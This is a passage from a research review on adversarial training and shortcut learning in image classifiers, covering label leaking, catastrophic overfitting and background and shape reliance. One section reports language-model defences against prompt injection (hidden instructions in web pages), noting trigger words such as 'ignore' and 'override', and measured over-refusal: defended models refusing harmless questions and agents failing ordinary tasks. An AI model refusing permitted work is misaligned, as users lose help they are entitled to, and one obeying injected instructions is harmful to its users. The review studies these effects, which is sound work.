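Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training on their images of digits and vehicles, with an ℓ∞ budget that let each pixel change by up to 0.3. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the vehicle photographs. The size of the budget probably explains much of why they did. A bright handwritten digit stays recognisable under changes of that size, but the budget is almost ten times the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10 photographs.

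*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports the opposite result with a different adversary, which could change the digit's pixels by up to 1 (their full range) but not the photograph's. The table shows accuracy after the researchers randomised the digits, so that only the photograph was informative.

| Network | Standard training | Adversary changes all pixels by up to 0.3 | Adversary changes only the digit |
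|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1% | 51.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary joined images fell from about 100% to about 90% because the networks no longer used an almost perfect cue. Simplicity bias is therefore not an unavoidable result of the architecture or gradient descent, but overcoming it this way required the researchers to know which half of the image contained the shortcut.

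An adversary without that knowledge can still remove a shortcut that is small enough. In another experiment, *Better Safe Than Sorry* added a different faint random pattern to each class of CIFAR-10 training images. A standard ResNet-18 then scored 10.1% on clean test images, which is chance, so it had apparently learned the patterns and little else. With ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255, a budget large enough to cancel the patterns, accuracy was 84.6%, close to the 85.2% of an adversarially trained network that had never seen them. Random noise within the same budget gave only 27.6%, so the direction of the perturbations mattered.

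### Attack and training may never settle

The analysis so far assumes that training approaches a solution of the min-max problem. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) showed that this can fail even for a linear classifier. The paper treats training as a game. In each round, the adversary attacks the current classifier, and the classifier then refits completely to the attacked data.

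A feature is *non-robust* in their model if its mean is no larger than the ℓ∞ budget. For example, the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues have a mean of 0.04, and the budget is 0.08. If such a feature has a positive weight, the attack shifts its mean to −0.04, so the next classifier gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attack shifts the mean to 0.12, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough non-robust features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge.

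Yet the game has an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the classifier is the same and gives the non-robust features zero weight. The adversary shifts the mean of each of these features to zero, so the classifier gains nothing by using them. Replacing the adversary with its exact formula also gives them zero weight, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In experiments on synthetic data, however, alternating training produced fluctuating weights, perfect accuracy on clean data and no robustness.

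A deep network usually takes one small training step per attack instead of refitting completely, which should make the swings smaller. The result still means that a network can keep using features that the adversarial objective would eliminate if training converged. These may be faint shortcuts that the network still partly relies on, or faint plumage details that carry useful information.

### When perturbations add features and when they remove them

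Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network use more features of the kind it already relies on while it still ignores another kind. They gave networks ten five-slab features with narrow gaps between the classes and ten seven-slab features with gaps three times as wide. A network using all the five-slab features could be robust up to an ℓ2 budget of about 0.30, and one using all twenty features could reach 0.62. Wide networks trained with budgets up to 0.25 were perfectly accurate under attack because they combined several five-slab features, but they still ignored the seven-slab ones. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where they would have needed both kinds, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

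As in the regression theory, training against an ℓ2 adversary favors combining features, but a network can combine only the features that gradient descent learns during adversarial training. If the shortcuts are the easy features to learn, combining more of them increases robustness to perturbations without making the network use core features.

With ℓ∞ budgets, the number of features a network relies on can fall instead. *Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-Adversarial Training* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a few input features dominated the predictions of ℓ∞-trained image classifiers, and more so as the budget grew. Covering those features or replacing them with noise could harm these networks more than it harmed standard ones. This resembles the effect of the ℓ1 penalty in linear models, though linear models are only a rough guide to deep networks.

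Concentration can reduce or increase reliance on a shortcut, depending on which features remain. If the shortcut is faint, as with the random patterns on CIFAR-10, the adversary removes it and the network has to learn the object. If the shortcut is large and simple and the core features are faint or complicated, the network drops the core features first or never learns them.

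## When the perturbations themselves become a shortcut

The previous sections covered shortcuts that were already in the data. Adversarial training can also create a new shortcut, because the adversary usually computes each perturbation from the image's true label. If the perturbation follows a recognisable pattern, a network can use the pattern to predict the label and rely less on the bird.

### Label leaking

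Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect in an ImageNet classifier trained on a mix of clean images and images attacked with FGSM, a single-step attack. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images and 88.7% of images attacked with a maximum perturbation of 8/255, so the attack raised accuracy by 12 points instead of lowering it.

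They called the effect *label leaking*. They argue that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, which the network learns to recognise. They also trained and tested a network with a single-step attack that doesn't use the true label and instead moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared with attacks that used many steps.

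A linear model cannot exploit the leak, because a step that lowers its score at the start keeps lowering it all the way. A network with a curved response can. As a made-up example, suppose one pixel has the same value in every clean image, so it carries no information about the label. Let z be the change to this pixel as a fraction of the budget, and suppose it adds this amount to the score for class +1:

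h(z) = z − 4z³

The slope at z = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to z = −1 to lower the score of a class +1 example. But h(−1) = 3, so the score rises. For class −1, FGSM moves the pixel to z = 1 and the score falls by 3, which also helps the network. The pixel now predicts the label perfectly, but only in attacked images. For class +1, an attack with small steps would stop near z = −0.29, which lowers the score by 0.19.

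### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step adversarial training, a network sometimes suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes one CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The network still resisted FGSM, the attack used in training, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong.

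He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether collapsed networks use the label information in the perturbation. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation from that label. FGSM changes an image to make the given label less likely, so with ten classes the network should choose the random label less than 10% of the time. Collapsed networks chose it up to about 40% of the time with a budget of 8/255. With a budget of 16/255, they chose it more than 90% of the time, which means their predictions depended almost entirely on the perturbation rather than the image.

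He and colleagues located the part of the network responsible. At 8/255, removing one of the 64 channels in the first layer cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The effect was less specific to FGSM images in a larger network, where removing one channel also lowered clean accuracy by 10 points.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the cue to a backdoor, a trigger that someone plants in training data to control a model's predictions. They added a penalty on patterns shared by the perturbations of one class, which raised the network's final accuracy under 10-step PGD from zero to 34% at a budget of 16/255. They take this to confirm that the perturbations contain class-specific triggers. However, a very different penalty, on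 unusually large weights, also prevented the collapse, so the success of a remedy is weak evidence about the cause, and the random-label test is more convincing.

Pan disputes that the network finds a better solution. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way and was no lower at the end, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss.

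If a shortcut caused the collapse, the loss should have fallen. But Pan's measurements end about 600 batches after the collapse, and He and colleagues found that reliance on the label in the perturbation kept growing as training continued. Drift may start the collapse, and the network may learn to use that label afterwards.

### Adding class patterns to the images

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, asked whether a shortcut already in the images can trigger the collapse. They added a fixed pattern for each class to the CIFAR-10 images:

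new image = x + β v(y)

Each v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s, so β is the size of the change to every pixel. The patterns predict the label perfectly. FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255 without the patterns, but it collapsed at both when they were added with β close to ε. Much weaker patterns made little difference, and much stronger ones gave high robustness because the network could rely on the patterns alone. Random patterns also triggered the collapse, as did patterns added to several other image datasets.

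The middle range is special because ordinary images already vary along the directions of the patterns. In a two-class version under an ℓ2 budget, let γ be the largest such variation. A linear classifier that uses only the pattern is always right on clean images if β is greater than γ, but it is robust only up to:

ε = β − γ

With β = 8 and γ = 3, it can withstand a budget of 5 but not 6. To be robust at 6, a classifier also has to use the rest of the image.

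Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, then tested what they had learned to use by showing them images with the right pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern. The network with standard training used only the patterns and got almost no answers right when the pattern was wrong. The network trained with PGD used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM network did too until about the eighth epoch, when it collapsed and began using only the patterns.

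All three networks had the same shortcut available. The stronger adversary reduced reliance on it, but the weaker one did so only while its attack worked.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the collapse to curvature in the network's loss. To become robust, the network has to combine the easy pattern with harder image features, which makes the loss more sharply curved. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear within the budget, so its perturbations eventually become ineffective as the curvature grows. The network then no longer needs the harder features and stops using them.

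Their measurements fit this account. Curvature rose at first under both methods, then levelled off with PGD but ended about 100 times higher with FGSM. As a control, they removed each image's components along the pattern directions. This made it unnecessary to combine the two kinds of feature, and training did not collapse at any setting they tried. The evidence is less direct for ordinary images, where curvature also rises sharply at the collapse but nobody has identified the features responsible.

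### What the remedies do to the cue

The most direct remedy is to compute the attack without the true label. This stops label leaking but does not make single-step training robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the single-step least-likely-class attack, and its accuracy was only 3.0% against a multi-step version of that attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 1.8% for standard training.

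Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting keep the true label and change something else. *SORA* (2026) groups earlier methods by strategy, including random noise in the attack, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Many of them work at small budgets and fail at large ones:

- **Random starting points.** In tests by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed in all three runs. He and colleagues used seven PGD steps to find a more harmful starting point, and training still collapsed at that budget.
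- **More attack steps.** PGD is usually stable, but He and colleagues found that it also collapsed at 16/255 when each step was 12/255 or larger, however many steps it took.
- **Smoother gradients.** GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point, which keeps the single-step attack accurate. It prevented the collapse on the images with added patterns, but stronger patterns required a stronger penalty.
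- **Filtered images.** Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 before FGSM training. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 47.0%, close to the 50.6% of PGD training on the original images. At 16/255 it stayed at zero.

Filtering removes some features from the data, while the other three methods leave the cue in place but make it harder to use. Zhao and colleagues' penalty on unusually large weights also seems to work this way. Without the penalty, standard training on CIFAR-10 images with added class patterns would have reduced clean accuracy to about 10%. With it, accuracy was 86.5% for patterns of size 6/255, but only 46.6% for patterns of size 8/255. The penalty discouraged the network from using the patterns until they were strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

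Other remedies repair the network after a collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, which restored stable training, but they tended to collapse again. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation data drops sharply. On CIFAR-10, half the runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The reset needs a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, and it does not work with plain FGSM training.

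### Surface cues in language models

Language models face a related problem with *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. Developers train models on examples of attacks and harmless requests so that they resist these instructions. If the attacks share some superficial property, the model can learn to detect that property instead of the hidden instructions.

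In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. They put two harmless questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, into one prompt and counted how often the model refused to answer each.

| Model and training | Refused first question | Refused second question |
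|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so position predicts which text to reject. The evidence for trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues report that such words raise false refusals by up to 50 points, but that figure comes from a separate filter that screens prompts. On 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, defence training changed refusal rates by between -2.7 and +12.4 points. Deleting the words lowered five filters' refusal rates by 0.9 to 30.1 points.

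*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) extended the tests to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On 97 harmless tasks, undefended models produced a valid first action about 97% of the time, compared with 23% after StruQ and 53% after SecAlign. With SecAlign, Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks, up from 49.5% without the defense.

Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcuts, but the agent takes its first action before reading any outside text, so suspicious words in that text cannot be the cause. Most of StruQ's failures were also malformed commands rather than refusals. The training may instead have damaged the models' ability to use tools.

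Their second test bears more directly on whether the models rely on cues. It contained 289 attacks, many of them disguised or encoded, and 61 harmless technical texts that used security vocabulary. StruQ raised Llama 3's refusal rate on the harmless texts from zero to 70.5%, but lowered it on the attacks from 82.7% to 37.4%. With SecAlign, the model refused 24.6% of the harmless texts and 26.7% of the attacks. We would expect these results from a model that reacts to words instead of intent. But some of the attacks were disguised harmful requests, which StruQ and SecAlign don't address.

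Li and Zhao describe this kind of training as minimising the average loss on a fixed set of labelled examples. That is standard training on data that include attacks, rather than the min-max problem, because no adversary searches for the input that most harms the current model. The failures are therefore ordinary shortcuts. They resemble label leaking in that the method used to produce the attacks leaves a pattern the model can learn, but they are not evidence about worst-case perturbations.

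More varied data can break a particular correlation, but the model may then learn another. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes models trained to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's text. They relied on the type of task with one training set, and on how close the text was to the start of the prompt with a modified set. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses reliance on trigger words by adding harmless requests that contain words such as "ignore" and "override", paired with normal answers.

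Better defence training can avoid much of the damage to agents. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, produced valid first actions on 94.8% of Li and Zhao's tasks. It used a newer Llama model and a separate input channel for untrusted text, so its training data may not be the cause of the improvement.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI came closest to the min-max problem by generating new attacks while they trained GPT-5-Mini. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its helpfulness on general safety tests improved, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. Those averages do not separate the effect of the new attacks from the effect of the rest of the training, or measure whether the model still relies on position or trigger words.

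## What adversarially trained image models rely on

Much of the evidence about real networks comes from a set of ImageNet classifiers that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released with their 2020 paper, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* Moayeri and colleagues later tested ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s (a deeper version of the same design) from this set for reliance on backgrounds. In each group, five networks were trained with ℓ2 budgets between 0.25 and 5, and five with ℓ∞ budgets between 0.5/255 and 8/255. The baseline was a standard network of each size.

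### Background tests on twenty networks

ImageNet-9 gives the most direct comparison because it changes the background and needs no further training. Moayeri and colleagues mapped each network's 1,000 possible answers onto the nine broad classes and measured the background gap, which is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand.

Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the standard ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

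For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than the baseline's for all ten ℓ2 networks and for six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In both tests, the gap grew almost steadily with the budget.

Two further tests added noise to either the object or the background of each image. RIVAL10 is a ten-class dataset with every object's outline marked, and Salient ImageNet-1M has the core regions marked in images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score is the accuracy lost to noise on the object minus the accuracy lost to noise on the background, rescaled to account for each network's general noise tolerance. A low score means the network is relatively sensitive to the background.

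| Test | What changes | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | background | larger gap in 9 of 10 | larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | background | larger gap in 10 of 10 | larger gap in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | noise on object or background | score falls as budget grows | score falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | noise on core or other regions | score falls as budget grows | no such fall |

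Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the split in the last column comes from the scale of the backgrounds, which also matters for ℓ∞ training in their linear model. With 1,000 classes, many have similar backgrounds, so a small perturbation may be enough to make a background fit the wrong class. But RIVAL10 also required a new final layer and Salient ImageNet did not, so comparing the two noise tests doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

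The noise scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Each score is a difference, so it falls if the network uses the background more or the object less.

The pattern held in other convolutional networks. Moayeri and colleagues tested ten adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50s, which have more channels per layer, and one ℓ2-trained network of each of five other designs. The Wide ResNet trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the standard one's, but some of the ℓ∞-trained networks had smaller gaps than the standard one.

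### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Adversarial training also made these networks less accurate on ordinary images. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classified 56.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect classifiers, cites earlier evidence that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Anything that makes a network less accurate might therefore increase its background gap.

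The two norms offer a partial check on this explanation. Moayeri and colleagues point out that if the networks are paired by budget, from smallest to largest, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks in each pair have similar accuracy on ordinary images:

| Budget | ResNet-18, ℓ2 | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50, ℓ2 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 0.25, ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 67.4% | 66.1% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| ℓ2 0.5, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 65.5% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 72.1% |
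| ℓ2 1, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 62.3% | 59.6% | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| ℓ2 3, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| ℓ2 5, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 45.6% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 54.5% |

Low accuracy can't be the whole cause of the enlarged background gaps, so the norm must matter too. In nine of the ten pairs, the ℓ∞ network is less accurate than the ℓ2 network, yet the ℓ∞ networks had enlarged gaps much less often.

At least one of the two ℓ2 networks trained with the smallest budget, 0.25, also showed a larger gap on ImageNet-9, since only one ℓ2 network did not. Neither of the two had lost more than 2.4 points of ordinary accuracy.

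Lower accuracy could still account for part of the effect at large budgets, where the gaps were widest. The counts are also less conclusive than they seem, because each standard network is the baseline for ten comparisons. If one baseline had an unusually small gap, all ten would be affected. The twenty networks share a training recipe, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one method than to twenty independent tests.

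### What a new final layer measures

The Waterbirds result depends on the last layer as well as the features below it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only the last layer of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. This made the network rely less on backgrounds in ImageNet-9, with little loss of accuracy on the original images. A network can evidently contain good core features even when its last layer gives too much weight to the background.

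In the Waterbirds test, the new layer was trained on data in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. It would have favoured whichever features best separated the two classes. A larger gap could therefore mean that adversarial training made the background easier to detect from the features, or that it made the bird harder to detect. Telling waterbirds from landbirds may depend on small details of the bill, feet and plumage, which an adversary can easily alter.

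Fitting a new final layer to data with no link between bird and background would help separate these explanations. If an adversarially trained network still did worse than a standard one on birds with mismatched backgrounds, its features would probably contain less information about the bird. If the two did equally well, the problem would mostly be how the original final layer weighted the features.

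The distinction may not matter in practice. Many people adapt a pretrained network by fitting a new final layer to their own data. If those data contain a shortcut, the Waterbirds test is a fair guide to how the adapted network would behave.

### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

The tests above use edited images. For a more natural test, Moayeri and colleagues used ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet and contains photos people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. They compared ObjectNet with ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures but doesn't change which backgrounds the objects appear against.

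They divided each network's accuracy on the altered images by its ImageNet accuracy to allow for differences in ordinary accuracy. The ratio was roughly constant across the networks for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower in the adversarially trained ones. They concluded that adversarial training harms performance on natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

This is what greater reliance on backgrounds would produce, but there are other possible reasons for it. One is the ratio itself, which is a fair control only if accuracy on ObjectNet is proportional to accuracy on ImageNet. Suppose that all standard networks, good and bad, followed this made-up rule:

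ObjectNet accuracy = 0.8 × ImageNet accuracy − 25

A standard network that scores 75.8% on ImageNet would score 35.6% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.47. A weaker standard network that scores 56.1% on ImageNet would score 19.9% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.35. The ratio would fall even though neither network was adversarially trained.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They fit a line β that predicts a model's score on shifted data from its score on ordinary data, then look at how far each model lies from the line:

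effective robustness = score on shifted data − β(score on ordinary data)

On ObjectNet, fitting a line to standard networks of varying quality would show whether adversarially trained networks do worse than their ordinary accuracy predicts. A simpler check would compare two networks of equal accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 (69.8%) and the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4%) are nearly equal in accuracy, though they differ in size.

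Another possible reason is that ObjectNet changes how the object looks as well as its background. Moayeri and colleagues treat its rotations and viewpoints as changes to spurious features only, but a chair seen from above has a different outline from one seen from the side. A network that relies heavily on outlines could lose more accuracy as a result.

Rotation seems to be a particular weakness. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested networks from the same release on altered images from 16 broad classes. On images with only the colour removed, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 92.8% and the standard one 97.2%, so the first gave about 5% fewer correct answers. On rotated images the scores were 63.8% and 73.9%, or about 14% fewer. Rotating a picture turns the object and its background together,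 so a broken correlation between them cannot explain the extra loss.

The same tests contradict the claim that adversarial training does harm only when correlations break. On images with altered contrast, the standard ResNet-50 was 83.6% accurate and the adversarially trained one only 32.1%, even though changing the contrast leaves every object in its usual surroundings. The ratio on ImageNet-C probably stays steady because gains on some corruptions offset losses on others in the average.

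ObjectNet is therefore weaker evidence about backgrounds than ImageNet-9. It has the advantage of using real photographs, but it changes too many things at once to show which of them causes the loss.

### Shape and texture

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training gives networks better features. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, such as fur or feathers, whereas people rely mostly on shape. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) tested whether adversarial training changes this preference.

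They altered test images in ways that remove texture but keep outlines. One method repainted each image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Another pushed the value v of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards black or white:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

The image stays the same at p = 2, but at p = 1,024 nearly every pixel value becomes 0 or 1, which leaves mostly strong edges.

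Zhang and Zhu also accounted for the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks by stopping a standard network's training early, so that its accuracy on ordinary images was close to theirs. The table shows results for Caltech-256, a set of images in 257 categories, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The scores on altered images count only images that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

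| Network | Caltech: ordinary | Repainted | Black and white | Tiny ImageNet: ordinary | Repainted | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 72.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Standard, stopped early | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 60.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 18.8% | 34.0% |

The network whose training was stopped early shows that lower accuracy alone doesn't produce the improvement. The gain over the fully trained standard network is small on repainted Caltech images, but the other gains are large.

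Zhang and Zhu also cut images into pieces and shuffled them, which keeps the texture but destroys the shape. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than standard ones in most of these tests. Together, the results are good evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

Later tests extended this to larger networks. Gavrikov and colleagues used *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear covered in a pattern of clocks. The standard ResNet-50 classified 17.4% of the images by shape. Adversarial training raised this to 44.0% with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3 and 43.1% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. People classified 77.6% by shape.

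Unlike the background effect, the shift towards shape is about equally strong under both norms, which suggests that the two effects have at least partly different causes.

It is less clear how much a preference for shape helps with new data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. They measured *shape bias* on cue-conflict images as the share of correct answers that matched the shape. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Among the adversarially trained networks, performance on most kinds of test rose and then fell as shape bias increased. These networks did best on drawings and other renditions at a shape bias of about 0.5.

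Small perturbation budgets helped models handle changes of style. The table compares two ResNet-50s released by Salman and colleagues, one trained with the same code as the other but with a budget of zero.

| Test images | ℓ2 budget 0 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Cartoons, paintings and other renditions | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| Stylised photographs | 34.4% | 43.9% |
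| ImageNet-C corruptions | 40.9% | 40.8% |

These are mostly diversity shifts, so the improvement is useful but doesn't show that the network would be better at classifying a landbird in front of a lake.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model it tested showed more shape bias when the background texture in the test images was less prominent, and that most models preferred shape when the backgrounds were clean. The usual cue-conflict score therefore partly reflects how easily a strongly textured background distracts a network, so a higher score need not mean the network has learned more about outlines.

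### How shape bias and background reliance can rise together

A network that relies more on shape does not necessarily rely less on the background. The outline of a shoreline, for example, is a shape but belongs to the background. The texture of a bird's plumage is a core feature if it identifies the bird in any setting, so a network that stops using texture can lose part of its evidence about the object.

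Suppose, as a made-up example, that a bird's outline adds 1 to the score for the right class, its plumage adds 2 and a matching background adds 1. Suppose also that adversarial training reduces the plumage's contribution to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. The outline's share of the evidence from the bird itself rises from 33% to 77%, but the background's share of the whole score also rises, from 25% to 43%. If the background is misleading and subtracts 1 instead, the score is 2 for the original network and 0.3 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network is much closer to a mistake, although its use of the background has not changed.

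Gavrikov and colleagues suggest why plumage would suffer most. Textures consist largely of fine detail (*high frequencies*), while outlines depend on coarser patterns (*low frequencies*). Adversaries can change fine detail with small perturbations, so adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to it and more dependent on coarse patterns.

Zhang and Zhu's results on filtered Caltech-256 images support this. When they removed the fine detail, a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations still recognised 71.1% of the images it had classified correctly before filtering, compared with 15.8% for a standard network. When they removed the coarse patterns instead, the adversarially trained network recognised 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%.

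Many background cues are coarse, such as a blue lower half or a band of green. An adversary with a small budget cannot easily remove them, for the same reason it could not remove the colour tint that Moayeri and colleagues added to CIFAR-10. A network that becomes less sensitive to fine detail may therefore still use the water and the bird's outline but no longer use the plumage.

This account reconciles the two sets of findings, but it is still partly conjecture. A direct test would filter the object and the background separately, then measure how much each contributes. The account also doesn't explain why ℓ2 training increased background reliance more consistently than ℓ∞ training, since networks trained with either norm shifted towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues found that ℓ∞ networks did better on images reduced to fine detail and ℓ2 networks did better on images reduced to coarse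 patterns, which might be part of the reason.

### Transfer to new tasks

Salman and colleagues tested the released networks as starting points for other tasks, a practice called *transfer learning*. The tasks were classifying images from twelve datasets, detecting objects, and tracing their outlines. The adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Their features must therefore contain information that is useful beyond the ImageNet classes.

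However, useful features are not necessarily core features. A transfer test normally draws its training and test images from the same source, so a background that predicts the label in the training set will also predict it in the test set. Features that represent backgrounds clearly could therefore raise the score. For example, if boats appear on water in both sets, a network that recognises water well has an advantage.

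The Waterbirds experiment also tests transfer, but half of its test images break the correlation. Networks from the same release showed larger gaps on it, at least with ℓ2 training. This is compatible with high average accuracy on new tasks, which shows that the features are informative but not how much the classifier depends on one cue. The gap measures that dependence, so someone choosing a pretrained network for data with a suspected shortcut would need to know it.

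### Large benchmarks and newer architectures

Much larger comparisons of robust models mostly address a different question. Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models, mainly adversarially trained ones, on 23 kinds of shifted data and six kinds of unfamiliar attack. For most of the shifted datasets, they found a strong linear relation between a model's performance on ordinary data and on the shifted data.

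Accuracy under attack fell sharply when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. One of the best CIFAR-10 models available in 2023 classified 70.7% of ordinary test images correctly under attack, but only 44.4% of shifted images on average. Without an attack, its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet, extending the linear trend between robustness on ordinary and shifted images suggests that even a model with perfect robustness on ordinary images would reach only 43% on shifted ones. This limit assumes that new methods would follow the same trend as those available in 2023.

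The benchmark is a weak test of reliance on shortcuts, because fifteen of its 23 shifts are corruptions such as noise, fog and blur, which leave the background in place. Most of the rest are new collections of similar photographs or images in different styles. ObjectNet is included, but its score is averaged with the others. The results show that robustness to attack does not carry over well to changed data, but not which features are responsible.

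Results also varied by architecture in Li and colleagues' comparison, where vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did best relative to the linear trend. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same shift towards shape in a transformer called XCiT as in convolutional networks. The smallest XCiT chose the shape in 25.6% of cue-conflict images after standard training and 46.8% after ℓ∞ adversarial training.

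But the transformer also lost more accuracy than the ResNet-50 on other altered images. Its average accuracy across 17 test sets fell from 68.9% to 60.6%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 54.5% to 53.1% with the same ℓ∞ budget. None of these test sets swaps the background while keeping the object, and Moayeri and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so it remains an open question whether adversarial training also makes transformers rely more on backgrounds.

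*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggests that the type of perturbation affects which features a network relies on. It trained networks on Waterbirds using only altered images labelled with the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. With ordinary adversarial perturbations, the networks focused heavily on backgrounds. With *plausible counterfactuals*, which change an image so that it realistically resembles another class, they focused more on the bird, and accuracy on the worst group was 12% higher than with standard training on the original images.

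That procedure is not adversarial training, because no adversary attacks the network as it learns. The comparison is still informative because both kinds of perturbation push an image towards another class. Networks seem to learn different features from small changes chosen only to mislead a network than from changes that would make sense to a person.

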